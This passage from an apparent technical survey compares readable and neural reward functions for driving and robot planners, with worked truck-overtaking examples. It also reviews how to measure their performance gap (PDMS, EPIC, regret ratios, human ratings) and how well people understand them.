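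Once the tree is trained, the planner can instead use its single-path output, the reward of the most probable leaf. In the example this gives 2, 3, 1 and 0, the same as the ordinary tree. A person can trace each of these scores to two or three tests, whereas the soft score depends on every leaf. But the single-path output is again constant within each leaf, and training adjusted the soft output rather than this one. A comparison has to state which output the planner used, because readability measured on the single path and performance measured on the soft output describe two different rewards.

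Each test can also involve every feature. In the example, each test has only one nonzero weight, but training can produce a test such as 0.3 × gap − 0.8 × jerk + 0.02 × progress > 7, which is harder to read than a single threshold. For images, the same paper puts a small convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in pixels, inside each test. A person can still follow the branches but has to guess from example images what each test responds to.

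### Rules and short programs

A short program can combine thresholds with arithmetic. The one in the table returns −100 if the gap is below two metres. If the gap is between two and eight metres, it computes the weighted sum with a jerk weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5. Otherwise, it computes the ordinary weighted sum. The jerk weight therefore depends on the gap, an interaction that the additive model couldn't express.

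The program also has a fault that a careful reader can find by checking each boundary. If two trajectories have a jerk of 4 and the same progress, one with a gap of 7.9 metres scores 1.58 points more than one with a gap of 8.1 metres, because the penalty for jerk is lower below eight metres. A planner would exploit this by driving closer to the truck.

Gradual adjustment can't turn one program into another, so learning a program takes a different kind of search. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this search in FLORA, a system that learns rewards for robot arms from five demonstrations. A tracker first follows points on the gripper, the object and the target through the camera images. The language model then proposes programs that use these positions to compute the current stage of the task and a value for the progress so far. Bayesian optimisation, a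 method for tuning numbers in few trials, sets each program's thresholds and coefficients. A program scores well if it identifies the right stage and its progress value rises during successful demonstrations. The language model then revises the best programs using their scores.

FLORA uses the progress value as a potential, which means that the robot is rewarded for changes in it:

R′ = R + γφ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)

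R is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, φ is the program's progress value, sₜ and sₜ₊₁ are successive states, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. A 1999 theorem guarantees that adding such a term doesn't change which policy is best. The readable program therefore affects how fast the robot learns, but with unlimited training it would not affect the robot's final behavior, which R alone determines. If a network replaces the program, the difference in performance mostly measures learning speed.

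In the truck example, let φ be the distance covered so far and γ be 1. The changes in φ add up to 150, 190, 210 and 240 for the four candidates, regardless of how the gap changed along the way. In general, the sum depends only on the first and last states, so a penalty for a near miss would have to be part of R. Xu and colleagues add a bonus for the highest level of progress reached, so that dropping an object at the last moment doesn't erase the credit for lifting it. They acknowledge that their reward still discourages necessary backward steps, such as partly withdrawing a jammed peg before trying again.

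### Weights that depend on the situation

Keeping to the centre of the lane matters more on a straight road than in a bend, and no fixed weight is right for both. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Style Encoder*, keep the weighted sum but have a network set its weights anew in every planning cycle:

θₖ₊₁ = g(fₖ, aₖ)

The network g outputs θₖ₊₁, the weights for the next cycle. Its inputs are the features fₖ and actions aₖ of all the trajectories that the planner sampled in the current cycle. Training uses the same error signal as for a fixed weighted sum, but back-propagates it through the weights to the network's parameters.

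Suppose such a network raises the weight on the gap from 0.1 to 0.3 in rain. The car now stays behind the truck, with a score of 16.25. An engineer can see the change by logging the weights in every cycle, but can't tell from the network's parameters what weights it will produce in fog. Within each cycle, the reward also has the same faults as any weighted sum. In dry weather, with the original weights, the car still chooses the close pass.

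The weights may also jump from one cycle to the next, which could make a car abandon a lane change halfway. In *Planning on the fast lane*, Rosbach, Li and colleagues (2020) address this by mixing the weights predicted in several recent cycles. A second network chooses the shares, which are positive and add up to one, so the new weight always lies between the lowest and highest recent values. For example, if the two most recent weights on the gap were 0.1 and 0.3, with shares of 0.25 and 0.75, the new weight would be 0.25. The system can also display which sampled trajectories it gave most attention when it summarised the situation, which shows where the information came from but not why it led to particular weights.

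A language model can set the weights too. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026) have a model turn a passenger's request and a description of the scene into six whole numbers from 1 to 10. These cover speed, acceleration, steering rate, steering angle, position in the lane and collision risk. The actual weight in the planner's cost function is

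weight = expert's value × chosen number / average of the six numbers

For "I'm feeling dizzy", the model chose 5 for speed, 7 for acceleration and 5 for collision risk. For "We are very late, please be quick", it chose 9, 2 and 5. The number for collision risk is the same, but the actual weight on risk is 86 for the dizzy passenger and 115 for the late one, because the averages differ (5.83 and 4.33). Risk still counts for less relative to speed when the passenger is late, because the weight on speed rises from 1.9 to 4.6. Interpreting such a reward therefore requires computing the ratios between the actual weights rather than looking at the chosen numbers.

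The passenger never sees the numerical weights. The language model describes the planned change in everyday words, and the passenger accepts or corrects it. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues note that such descriptions may not be faithful to what the model did. They also report a case in which the weights were readable and matched the request, but the car still crashed in simulation because the scene description was wrong. It stated that the car had safely joined the lane and that there was no immediate risk of collision, so the language model favoured speed. The car was still merging and hit another vehicle.

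### Networks on named features

A network with two hidden layers computes its reward in three steps:

h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂)

r(x) = w₃·h₂ + b₃

The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector w₃ hold weights, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are constants. Each entry of h₁ and h₂ is a hidden unit, which outputs zero until its weighted sum of inputs becomes positive and then rises linearly with that sum.

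One unit is easy to read. The small network in the table is the original weighted sum with one extra term:

−2 × max(0, 6 − gap − 0.2 × jerk)

The term is zero for the three original candidates, because their gaps are at least ten metres, and −9.4 for the close pass. When the term is active, an extra metre of gap adds 2.1 points instead of 0.1, and a unit of jerk subtracts 0.1 points instead of 0.5. So a single unit represents both the danger of short gaps and the greater tolerance of jerk when the gap is short.

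In a network with two layers of 100 units, the exchange rates at any point depend on which of the 200 units are active there, and they change whenever a unit switches on or off. A person can still plot the reward against the gap while holding jerk and progress fixed, but unlike an additive model's curve, that plot may change completely if jerk changes.

A network that takes named features as input can't express anything those features leave out. If no feature records the truck's indicator, two scenes that differ only in the indicator get the same score, however large the network is.

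### Networks on sensor data

Rosbach's (2024) dissertation, *A Hybrid Approach to Automated Driving*, moves from learned fixed weights to weights that depend on the situation, and then to a network that predicts the planner's values for each pixel of an image. With this network, comfort, safety and the movements of other vehicles are implicit in the predicted values instead of having separate terms.

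Earlier planners of this kind, such as the Neural Motion Planner and ST-P3, had a network assign a cost to every cell of a bird's-eye-view map, a grid of the road seen from above. Many of those cells lie where the car could not go within the planning horizon. Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, therefore predict costs only for trajectories that the car could drive. Their network turns camera images into lists of numbers that describe the road, the other vehicles and a few possible futures of the scene. From these it computes a cost for each trajectory i, possible future j and time step t:

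C(i, j, t) = C_min + σ(z) × (C_max − C_min)

Here z is the output of the network's last layer, and σ keeps the cost between the limits C_min and C_max.

In the truck example, suppose the truck stays in its lane with probability 0.9 and pulls out to the left with probability 0.1. The gentle overtake has a cost of 0.2 in the first future and 0.9 in the second, an average of 0.27. Staying behind has a cost of 0.3 in both, so the car overtakes. The last row of the table gives these averages with the sign reversed. If the cameras show the truck's indicator flashing, the network might raise the probability of pulling out to 0.5. The average cost of the gentle overtake then rises to 0.55 and the car stays behind, even though gap, jerk and progress have not changed.

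The actual planner is more cautious than one that uses a plain average. It uses the cost in the worst possible future for the early part of the plan and the average cost for the rest. If the early part is a quarter of the plan, the gentle overtake has a cost of 0.43 even without the flashing indicator, and the car stays behind.

An engineer can see from this model's output which trajectory has a high cost, at which moment and in which future, but can't tell from the parameters why. Abouelazm and colleagues also let an outside source, such as a monitor for traffic rules, raise the cost of a time step to C_max while the car is driving. This requires no understanding of the network, but C_max also limits how large the correction can be. Suppose costs run from 0 to 1, and a trajectory has a cost of 0.2 at each of 12 time steps. Raising one of them to 1 brings the average to only 0.27, so a planner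 that ranks trajectories by average cost would still prefer this trajectory to a safe one with a cost of 0.3 at every step.

### Readable functions and readable inputs

The last layer of the network with two hidden layers is a weighted sum with 100 weights and a constant, and anyone can do the arithmetic. But its inputs are the hidden units in h₂, which have no names, so an engineer can't learn anything about how the car will drive from knowing that unit 37 has a weight of −1.4. An engineer can read a reward only if they can follow the function and understand its inputs.

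| | Named inputs | Unnamed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Readable function | Weighted sum of gap, jerk and progress | Weighted sum of hidden units; tree with a small network on pixels in each test |
| Unreadable function | Network on gap, jerk and progress | Network on camera images |

An input is readable if a person knows what it refers to and could check its value by other means. The gap is readable because one can measure it, but labelling a learned feature "comfort" is not enough to make it readable.

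An input with a clear name can still have the wrong value. The cost function of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues includes a collision risk, a probability based on predictions of where other vehicles will go. If those predictions are poor, the risk can be wrong even though its weight looks sensible. FLORA's programs use the positions of the gripper and the object, which are easy to understand, but networks extract those positions from images. When the view is blocked, the positions, and therefore the reward, can be wrong even if the program is correct. Readable inputs let an engineer find such errors by checking the measurements separately, which is not possible for a network's hidden units.

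### Separating the function from the information

Several of the moves up this range change only the function that computes the reward, not the features it uses. One can train a weighted sum, an additive model, a tree, a program and a network on the same gap, jerk and progress features, so that any difference in the results comes from the form of the reward and how well training fitted it. The features must also cover the same stretch of time. Bewley's trees score single time steps and add up the results, while the truck example uses the maximum jerk of a whole trajectory. A sum over time steps can penalise every step with a jerk above 3, but it can't reproduce a penalty on the maximum. If the tree uses time steps and the network uses trajectory summaries, the network gets information that the tree lacks.

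Making the weights depend on the situation usually changes the function and the information together. In the rain example, the fixed weighted sum did worse partly because it had no feature for rain. Let rain be 1 when it is raining and 0 otherwise, and add one term:

reward = 0.1 × gap + 0.2 × rain × gap − 0.5 × jerk + 0.05 × progress

This readable formula with four weights gives exactly the same scores as the weights set by the network in both kinds of weather, so all of the improvement would have come from the information about rain. Rosbach, James and colleagues included a comparison of this kind, in which their network did about as well as linear rewards that were given prior knowledge of the situation. This suggests that the network's main advantage was recognising situations without that knowledge.

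Moving from named features to camera images also changes the information available to the reward model, and can add or remove it. Images may contain the truck's indicator, a child at the kerb or a wet road, none of which appears in three features. But a simulator can supply exact distances that a network would have to estimate from pixels. Xu and colleagues point out that earlier systems in which language models wrote reward programs generally relied on exact object positions, which a real robot doesn't have. Comparing one of those programs with a network that uses images would favour the program because it has exact positions, which have nothing to do with its readability.

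Xu and colleagues ran both kinds of comparison with FLORA. They compared it with reward models that take images, which differ from it in both inputs and function. They also replaced its program with a transformer, a common type of neural network, and trained it on the same tracked points with the same objective, so that only the function differed. The second comparison isolates how much a readable form helps or hurts performance. The equivalent for a driving system that takes camera images is to train a network on named features as well. Comparing that network with the structured reward measures the effect of the function, and comparing it with the image network measures the effect of the information, provided that the two networks are comparable in size and training.

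## How to measure performance

Even when two versions of a system differ only in the form of the reward, the performance gap G depends on J, the measure of performance. Some measures need only a file of recorded judgements and a few seconds of computing, while others need months of driving. A team would normally start with the quick measures and use the slow ones to answer the questions that remain.

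### Fit to held-out judgements and demonstrations

The easiest test is to set aside some of the judges' choices before training and see how well the reward predicts them. One can count the pairs that the reward puts in the wrong order, or average the logarithmic loss, −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward gave to the judge's actual choice. In the truck example, the weighted sum gives a probability of 0.62 that a judge prefers the gentle overtake to staying behind. The loss is 0.47 if the judge prefers the overtake and 0.97 if not. The count ignores how confident each prediction was, while the logarithmic loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. Multiplying the reward by ten leaves every pair in the same order, so the count stays the same, but the two losses become 0.007 and 5.01.

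Whether models are scored by the number of pairs they get wrong or by logarithmic loss can determine which one does better in a comparison. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) grew reward trees to minimise the number of wrong pairs and trained networks to minimise logarithmic loss, so each type of model had an advantage on the measure it was optimised for. Reporting both measures is safer. Even then, a better fit need not mean better behaviour, since the trees discussed earlier predicted preferences more accurately but led to worse flying.

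For demonstrations, researchers often measure how far the planned trajectory lies from the human driver's. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the driving benchmark of that name, gives reasons to distrust this measure. About 75 per cent of the scenes in nuScenes, a popular driving dataset, involve trivial straight driving. A network given only the car's own motion, with no sensor images, achieved state-of-the-art errors on that dataset. The measure also penalises a safe trajectory for differing from the recorded one. Closely matching the human trajectory is therefore weak evidence that a reward will make a car drive well.

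### Distance between reward functions

If an oracle is available, one can compare the learned reward with it without running a planner. Both must be evaluated on the same situations, because judging each reward on the behaviour of its own planner would mix differences in behaviour with differences between the rewards.

The best-known distance of this kind is EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020. It first removes potential-based terms, like the progress term in FLORA, since these don't affect which policy is best. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over the common set and converts it to a distance:

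D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

D is 0 when one reward is a rescaled copy of the other and 1 when they are exactly opposed. The second step alone shows how much D depends on the set of situations. In the truck example, the weighted sum and the small network give identical scores to the three original candidates, so D is 0. Adding the close pass, which the weighted sum scores at 11.35 and the network at 1.95, lowers ρ to −0.67 and raises D to 0.91. A common set without near-collisions would have hidden this important difference.

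Later measures of the distance between reward functions account for the environment differently. Blake Wulfe and colleagues' DARD (2022) uses a model of the dynamics to focus on transitions that could actually happen. Joar Skalse and colleagues designed STARC (2023) so that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss of performance.

Bewley and colleagues used two simpler comparisons between each learned reward and the oracle's reward. They recorded flights by aircraft that planned with the oracle, with some random actions added for variety, and correlated the two rewards at single time steps. They also compared how the two rewards ranked whole flights, using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For the weighted sum and the network on the four truck candidates, three pairs agree and three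 disagree, so τ is 0. The two comparisons can give different results because a learned reward may rank flights correctly but be wrong at individual time steps. The recorded flights also stay mostly close to good behaviour, so they may never reach the situations where a planner would exploit an error in the learned reward.

### Regret under a known oracle

Running the planner brings those errors into the measurement. Let J(x) be the average return, according to the oracle, of a system that plans with reward x. The oracle regret ratio is

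ORR = (J(oracle) − J(learned)) / (J(oracle) − J(random))

where J(random) is the average return of a system that acts at random. Suppose the oracle gives an average of −60 to flights planned with the oracle itself, −78 to flights planned with a tree, and −420 to random flights. The tree's ratio is (−60 + 78)/(−60 + 420) = 18/360 = 0.05. If a network's flights average −69, its ratio is 0.025. G is then −69 + 78 = 9, which is the difference between the two ratios multiplied by 360. A ratio below zero means that the learned reward led to better flights than the oracle did, as in some of the aircraft runs.

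The ratio makes tasks with different scales comparable, but it depends heavily on how badly random behaviour does. For the task of chasing another aircraft, Bewley and colleagues used this oracle:

R = −(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll + 100 × [altitude below 50])

The last bracket is 1 below the safe altitude and 0 otherwise. A flight that spends 10 of its 20 time steps too low loses 1,000 points from that term. If random flights often do this, the denominator becomes large and a noticeable loss in tracking looks negligible. If random flights scored −3,660 instead of −420, the tree's ratio in the example would be 0.005. The raw returns should therefore be reported alongside the ratio.

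An oracle also makes the problem easier than a real judge would. The three oracles were built only from the 30 features that the learned rewards received, so perfect learning was possible in principle. A pilot may react to something those features don't record. Bewley and colleagues spent several hours adjusting the oracles until the flights looked reasonable, and they note that many other formulas would have been equally reasonable.

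### Scores from simulated driving

Researchers have no agreed oracle for driving, so they use scores that measure collisions, progress and comfort. In a closed-loop simulator such as CARLA, the car's actions affect what it encounters next, so small errors can accumulate. *MomADv2* (2026) reports the Driving Score, a common measure in such tests that combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions.

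Even progress is hard to score. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compare a car that always stops halfway with one that refuses half its trips and completes the rest. Both cover half the distance on average, but the researchers would much rather use the second, because it never leaves anyone stranded.

*NAVSIM* replaces the closed loop with something cheaper. The planner sees real sensor data once and commits to a trajectory for four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along it while the other road users do whatever they did in the recording. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score:

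PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

Every term lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply the result by 100. NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP is the car's progress as a fraction of the progress a rule-based planner found to be safely possible. TTC is 0 if at any moment the car would hit something within a set time if it kept its current speed and heading. C is comfort, judged by limits on acceleration and jerk. The trajectories in this table are invented.

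| Trajectory | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives well | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 91.7 |
| Cuts a corner over the kerb | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clips a traffic cone | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 45.8 |
| Follows too closely | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 50.0 |
| Stays parked | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 58.3 |

The first trajectory scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.917. The second is identical except that the car briefly leaves the road, which sets one of the multipliers, and therefore the whole score, to zero. The terms inside the brackets can compensate for one another. An uncomfortable ride lowers the score as much as losing 40 per cent of the possible progress, and following too closely lowers it as much as making no progress.

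To test whether PDMS predicts closed-loop results, *NAVSIM* ran 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners through 396 scenarios in the nuPlan simulator. For every type of planner, the closed-loop score correlated better with PDMS than with a score based on distance from the human trajectory. However, PDMS is a reimplementation of nuPlan's closed-loop score, so the two reward much the same things. The result supports using four seconds of simulation in place of fifteen, but doesn't show that either score measures good driving. *NAVSIM* also warns that a high PDMS need not mean a high closed-loop score, because in the PDMS simulation the other vehicles don't react and errors can't build up. Other papers sometimes blur this distinction. For example, *PLAN-S* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes NAVSIM as a closed-loop reactive benchmark.

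The benchmark's second version uses an extended score, EPDMS. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes both scores in the same general form, with multipliers for rules and an average for qualities that allow compromise. EPDMS adds multipliers for traffic lights and driving direction, and its average also includes lane keeping and more comfort terms. It also has a second stage, which restarts the planner from synthetic positions near the end of its first trajectory and gives more weight to the closest ones.

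Two papers that report an EPDMS may have used different versions of the metric. *DriveFuture* (2026) explains that the corrected version ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene, and that the earlier implementation did not apply this filter consistently. A value of G calculated from a mix of the two versions is meaningless.

### The circularity of PDMS

PDMS takes its name from a rule-based planner that generates candidate trajectories and uses this score to choose among them. The score is therefore a structured reward, and using it as J assumes that a short formula describes good driving. A structured reward with similar terms has an advantage, because its planner optimizes almost exactly what the test measures.

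Suppose a deep reward has learned from human drivers to slow down beside a parked van, where a child might step out. If slowing down lowers EP from 0.9 to 0.7, the car loses 8.3 points. It gains nothing unless a child steps out in the recording. The original PDMS also gives no credit for saving fuel or for obeying stop signs and traffic lights, and it mostly ignores vehicles behind the car.

The choice of scenes makes the problem worse. The team removed every scene in which the human driver's trajectory scored below 80, to exclude faulty annotations and scenes with no acceptable solution. But this also removed scenes in which the human drove sensibly and the formula wrongly gave a low score, where a reward learned from people could have shown its value.

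A network can gain the same advantage through training. The winner of the 2024 NAVSIM challenge learned to predict the subscores of sampled trajectories and used those predictions to choose a trajectory. PDMS therefore gives an advantage to rewards that resemble it, whether by design or by training. For a fair measurement of G, neither reward should be fitted to the score, and the structured one should not be copied from it.

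An average score can hide differences. Qiu and colleagues found that a hand-written cost scored 0.3 points higher than a learned one overall, but the learned cost scored higher on hard scenes. With about 12,000 test scenes, one more collision lowers the average by at most 0.008 points. *NAVSIM* reports a standard deviation of 0.56 points across runs of the same planner trained with different random seeds, so the drop from about 60 extra collisions could be mistaken for random variation.

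### Agreement with human raters

If PDMS and its successor matched human judgement closely, the circularity would matter less. Two recent studies tested this on difficult scenes.

In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) first scored the human drivers in NAVSIM with EPDMS. The drivers averaged 0.90 on the test scenes and lost most of their points on progress and lane keeping. The researchers then built 5,730 pairs of trajectories, each with the human's and an alternative, from scenes where they suspected the score was wrong. The main author labelled the 1,166 test pairs.

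In 503 of these pairs, the human's trajectory made less progress than the alternative and both had perfect scores on every other subscore, so EPDMS rated the alternative higher. The annotator chose the human's trajectory in 304 of them, so EPDMS agreed with the annotator in only 199, or 40 per cent. In the other 663 pairs, one trajectory was better at lane keeping and the other made more progress. The annotator chose the human's trajectory in 608 of these, but that count doesn't show how often EPDMS agreed with the annotator, because the human left the lane in some pairs and the alternative did in others.

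Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, asked annotators the simpler question of whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. They collected 33,577 two-second windows of human driving, again from scenes with low rule-based scores, and tested metrics on 1,083 of them. EPDMS reached an AUC of 57.7 per cent, where guessing gives 50. It matched the annotators on 66.9 per cent of windows when a score above 0.7 counted as reasonable, but on only 44.0 per cent when the threshold was 0.9. The annotators had called 76.7 per cent of the test windows reasonable, so answering "reasonable" every time would have matched them more often than EPDMS did at any threshold the researchers tried.

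Agreement is probably much higher on ordinary driving, which these figures don't measure. Both teams deliberately selected scenes in which the rules gave human drivers low marks, and a narrow range of scores makes any metric look less informative. The two studies also share two authors, and each proposes its own metric as a replacement. The first study relies on one annotator, who helped design the dataset. Still, the figures are low enough to rule out EPDMS as a stand-in for human judgement in unusual situations, where a deep reward that had learned when to bend a rule would show its advantage. The human filter now removes the penalty in some of these cases, such as when the human driver also left the lane, but not for a sensible departure that the recorded driver happened not to need.

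Asking people to rate the driving directly avoids the need for a formula. An evaluator can show people the same scene driven by each version of the system, in random order and without labels, and count how often they prefer the deep version. This shows which version people prefer but not by how much, since a slightly smoother stop counts the same as an avoided crash. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score instead uses numerical ratings. Experts score three reference trajectories for each scene, and a planner's score is based on the reference trajectory closest to its own. Song and colleagues object that without a public rubric, nobody can say what separates a 7 from an 8.

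Viewers of a video also miss things that passengers feel. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like. The car is never in danger, but for a moment the passenger can't know that. Surveys after each ride could capture this, but self-reports are biased. The researchers suggest that whether people use the service again may be a better sign.

### Road tests

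Only driving on real roads tests the sensors, the planner and other drivers' reactions together. Testers usually report the distance driven per unwanted event. California requires companies to report collisions and disengagements (when the autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over). Knox and colleagues point out that distance per disengagement doesn't account for how difficult the roads were, which software was running or how serious the consequences would have been.

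The measure also depends on the safety driver. A driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble lowers the distance per disengagement and raises the distance per collision, so reporting both is more informative. A comparison of two rewards should use the same drivers on the same routes, preferably without telling them which reward is active. Distance per fatality leaves no doubt about the severity of the events counted, but deaths are so rare that a test fleet may never produce a usable number. Each of these measures relates distance to one kind of event and leaves out comfort, fuel use and the effect on other people.

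### Exchange rates in published rewards

Any single number for performance implies a weighting of crashes against other outcomes, whether or not its designer intended one. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, examined ten in detail and were able to calculate this weighting for nine. For each of the nine, they estimated the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway, a car that stays parked and a car that arrives safely. In seven, the car that crashed got a higher total than the parked car, though one of those seven was for a racing video game.

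The original reward for CARLA barely penalises collisions. It adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, so wrecking the car cancels out only 0.02 millimetres of progress. Entering the other lane cancels out two metres. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route scores 501 points, compared with 0 for a parked car.

For the remaining two rewards, the researchers found the crash rate at which driving and staying parked are equally good. If p is the share of drives that succeed, this is where

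p × R(success) + (1 − p) × R(crash) = R(parked)

One of these rewards, for crossing an intersection, totals 0.8 for success, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for staying put, so p is 9.1/10.9 = 0.835, or about five safe crossings for every crash. Each crossing covers about 20 metres, so driving has a higher expected reward than staying put as long as the car travels more than 0.11 kilometres per collision. The other reward sets this limit at 1.02 kilometres, which still allows about 2,000 times as many crashes as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

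One defence of a small crash penalty is that a large one could teach a beginner policy never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that this is a training problem, and that the penalty can start small and rise to its true value as the policy improves. The defence doesn't apply to J, which isn't used for training. Most of these rewards were short formulas that anyone could have checked this way, so a readable reward helps only if someone does the arithmetic.

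The same test works on PDMS. In the table above, a parked car scores 58.3. A planner that drove perfectly in 59 of 100 scenes and hit another vehicle in the other 41 would score higher, at 59. A failed multiplier sets one scene's score to zero, but PDMS averages over scenes, so good scores in other scenes can offset a collision. In this example, each collision lowers the average by only one point.

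Another of their checks is that a score should measure outcomes, such as arriving or crashing, instead of rewarding behaviour that usually leads to good outcomes, such as staying in the centre of the lane. By that standard, the lane-keeping term in EPDMS doesn't belong in J. It is also one of the two terms on which human drivers lost most of their points.

### Keeping the measures separate

Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true utility. Their checks partly avoid this problem, because people agree on some comparisons even without a complete formula for utility. An evaluator can give a deep reward the inputs for a crash, a parked car and a safe arrival, and compute p as above. If the reward scores the crash above the parked car, it is wrong whatever the true utility is. Passing the check is much weaker evidence that the reward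 is right, because the check covers only three of the trajectories a planner might consider.

It is safest to report collisions, progress, comfort and human preferences separately, and to state an exchange rate only when combining them. As an invented example, suppose a car has four collisions per 10,000 kilometres and averages 30 km/h with a structured reward, but has five collisions and averages 32 km/h with a deep one. Over that distance, the car with the deep reward saves about 21 hours but has one more collision. G is therefore positive only for someone who would accept one more collision to save 21 hours of travel.

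Money can serve as the common unit, as Knox and colleagues suggest. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. If one collision in a thousand is fatal, the average collision costs 11,600 dollars in risk of death alone. At 20 dollars an hour, the time saved is worth about 420 dollars, so G is roughly −11,200 dollars per 10,000 kilometres. Readers who value time differently, or have a better estimate of how often collisions are fatal, can recompute G from the separate figures.

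## How to measure interpretability

The performance gap G measures how much performance is lost by using a readable reward. To decide whether that loss is acceptable, one also needs to know how much more people can learn from the structured reward than from the deep one. The labels "interpretable" and "black box" are not enough to determine this, because an engineer may learn very little from a tree with two hundred leaves and, given good tools, can learn something about a network. One can instead count the parts of a reward, or give the reward to people and measure what they can do with it.

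### Counting parts

The weighted sum in the truck example has three weights, the reward tree has four leaves, and the network with two hidden layers has 10,601 parameters. Such counts are easy to compute and don't depend on who does the counting. An algorithm can also use them during training, as Bewley and colleagues did when they penalized trees for each leaf.

Counts work best for comparing rewards that have the same form and use the same features. Counts for different forms are in different units, and a count doesn't measure whether anybody understands the inputs.

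### Testing whether people understand a reward

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes four tests for people who have received an explanation of a robot's reward. People describe in their own words how the robot decides, pick the relevant features from a list and weight them, choose the best of several trajectories, and demonstrate the trajectory they think would score highest. The first two tests measure knowledge of the reward formula, and the last two measure whether people can work out what behaviour follows from it.

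One can score a reader's knowledge of the formula by comparing the reader's ranking of each pair of features with the ranking given by the reward's weights. The score is the number of pairwise rankings the two share, divided by the number of distinct rankings that appear in either. In the truck example, the weights are 0.5 for jerk, 0.1 for gap and 0.05 for progress. A reader who puts gap first, then jerk, then progress gets two of the three pairs right. There are four distinct rankings in total, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. This measure depends on the units of the features. If the gap were in centimetres, its weight would be 0.001 and it would drop to last place, although the car would drive exactly as before. Asking about exchange rates is safer, such as how much progress makes up for losing a metre of gap.

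For demonstrations, a later version of the score is

BD = 1 − (R(best) − R(reader)) / (R(best) − R(worst))

where R is the reward that the reader is trying to understand. Suppose a reader has to pick the weighted sum's favourite among the three original truck candidates and picks staying behind. The score is 1 − (10.75 − 10.25)/(10.75 − 9.50) = 0.6. This is one minus a regret ratio, with the worst behaviour in place of random behaviour. The 2021 version divided by R(best) alone, which would give 0.95 here. Adding 100 points to every candidate would push that figure above 0.99, even though the reader made the same mistake.

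Asking people which of two trajectories has the higher reward is quicker and comes closest to what a planner does. Guessing gets half the answers right on average, so the test needs enough pairs. With 20 pairs, someone who guesses has about a 2 per cent chance of getting 15 or more right. In some pairs, the less sensible trajectory should have the higher reward, because otherwise the test mostly measures how well people know driving. For example, the weighted sum scores the close pass at 11.35 and the gentle overtake at 10.75, so a reader who ignored the formula and picked the more sensible manoeuvre would get this pair wrong.

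Knowing a reward function's formula and predicting the robot's behaviour seem to be partly separate skills. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) tested four measures of agreement between a person's reward and a robot's. A factor analysis of the results found two components, one reflecting features and weights and the other reflecting the behaviour that the rewards produce. A study that reports only one component may miss people who can recite the weights but can't predict what the robot will do.

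*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared several kinds of explanation for rewards of different sizes. Rewards with more features were associated with a higher workload and poorer understanding, so the number of features is at least a rough guide to readability. Showing people the reward directly worked well at every size, but full or nearly full information was also associated with a higher workload. Among the alternatives, grouping features into broader concepts supported understanding best and was associated with a lower workload for complex rewards.

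Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, looked for a way to predict these effects without running a study each time. They treat an explanation as a way of sorting situations into groups. Its complexity is the number of bits of information that the group gives about the situation, and its distortion is the average squared error in predicting the reward from the group. Suppose the four truck candidates are equally likely and have the tree's rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. One group for all four has a complexity of 0 bits and a distortion of 1.25. Splitting them into two groups at a gap of 15 metres raises the complexity to 1 bit and reduces the distortion to 0.25. Four separate groups have a complexity of 2 bits and no distortion.

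In the main experiment, 51 people saw coloured maps that explained the rewards on a grid of 25 squares. The researchers excluded six people for failed attention checks or incomplete answers. Each person ranked features by importance, drew the best path and rated the mental effort on a NASA questionnaire. On a grid with random rewards, distortion had a correlation of −0.83 with the ranking score and −0.68 with the path score, and complexity had a correlation of 0.53 with effort. On a grid whose rewards fell steadily with distance from one square, the corresponding figures were −0.97, −0.63 and 0.23, and the last could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). In a second experiment with colours, distortion still predicted the rankings but not the paths.

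The strong correlations with distortion are partly a result of the study's design. Sanneman and colleagues produced some of the high-distortion maps by grouping squares according to something irrelevant, such as their horizontal position, so nobody could have worked out the reward from those maps. The results are therefore better evidence of the effect of missing information than of how much complexity people can handle. A driving reward is also far more complex than these maps, which had at most eight regions.

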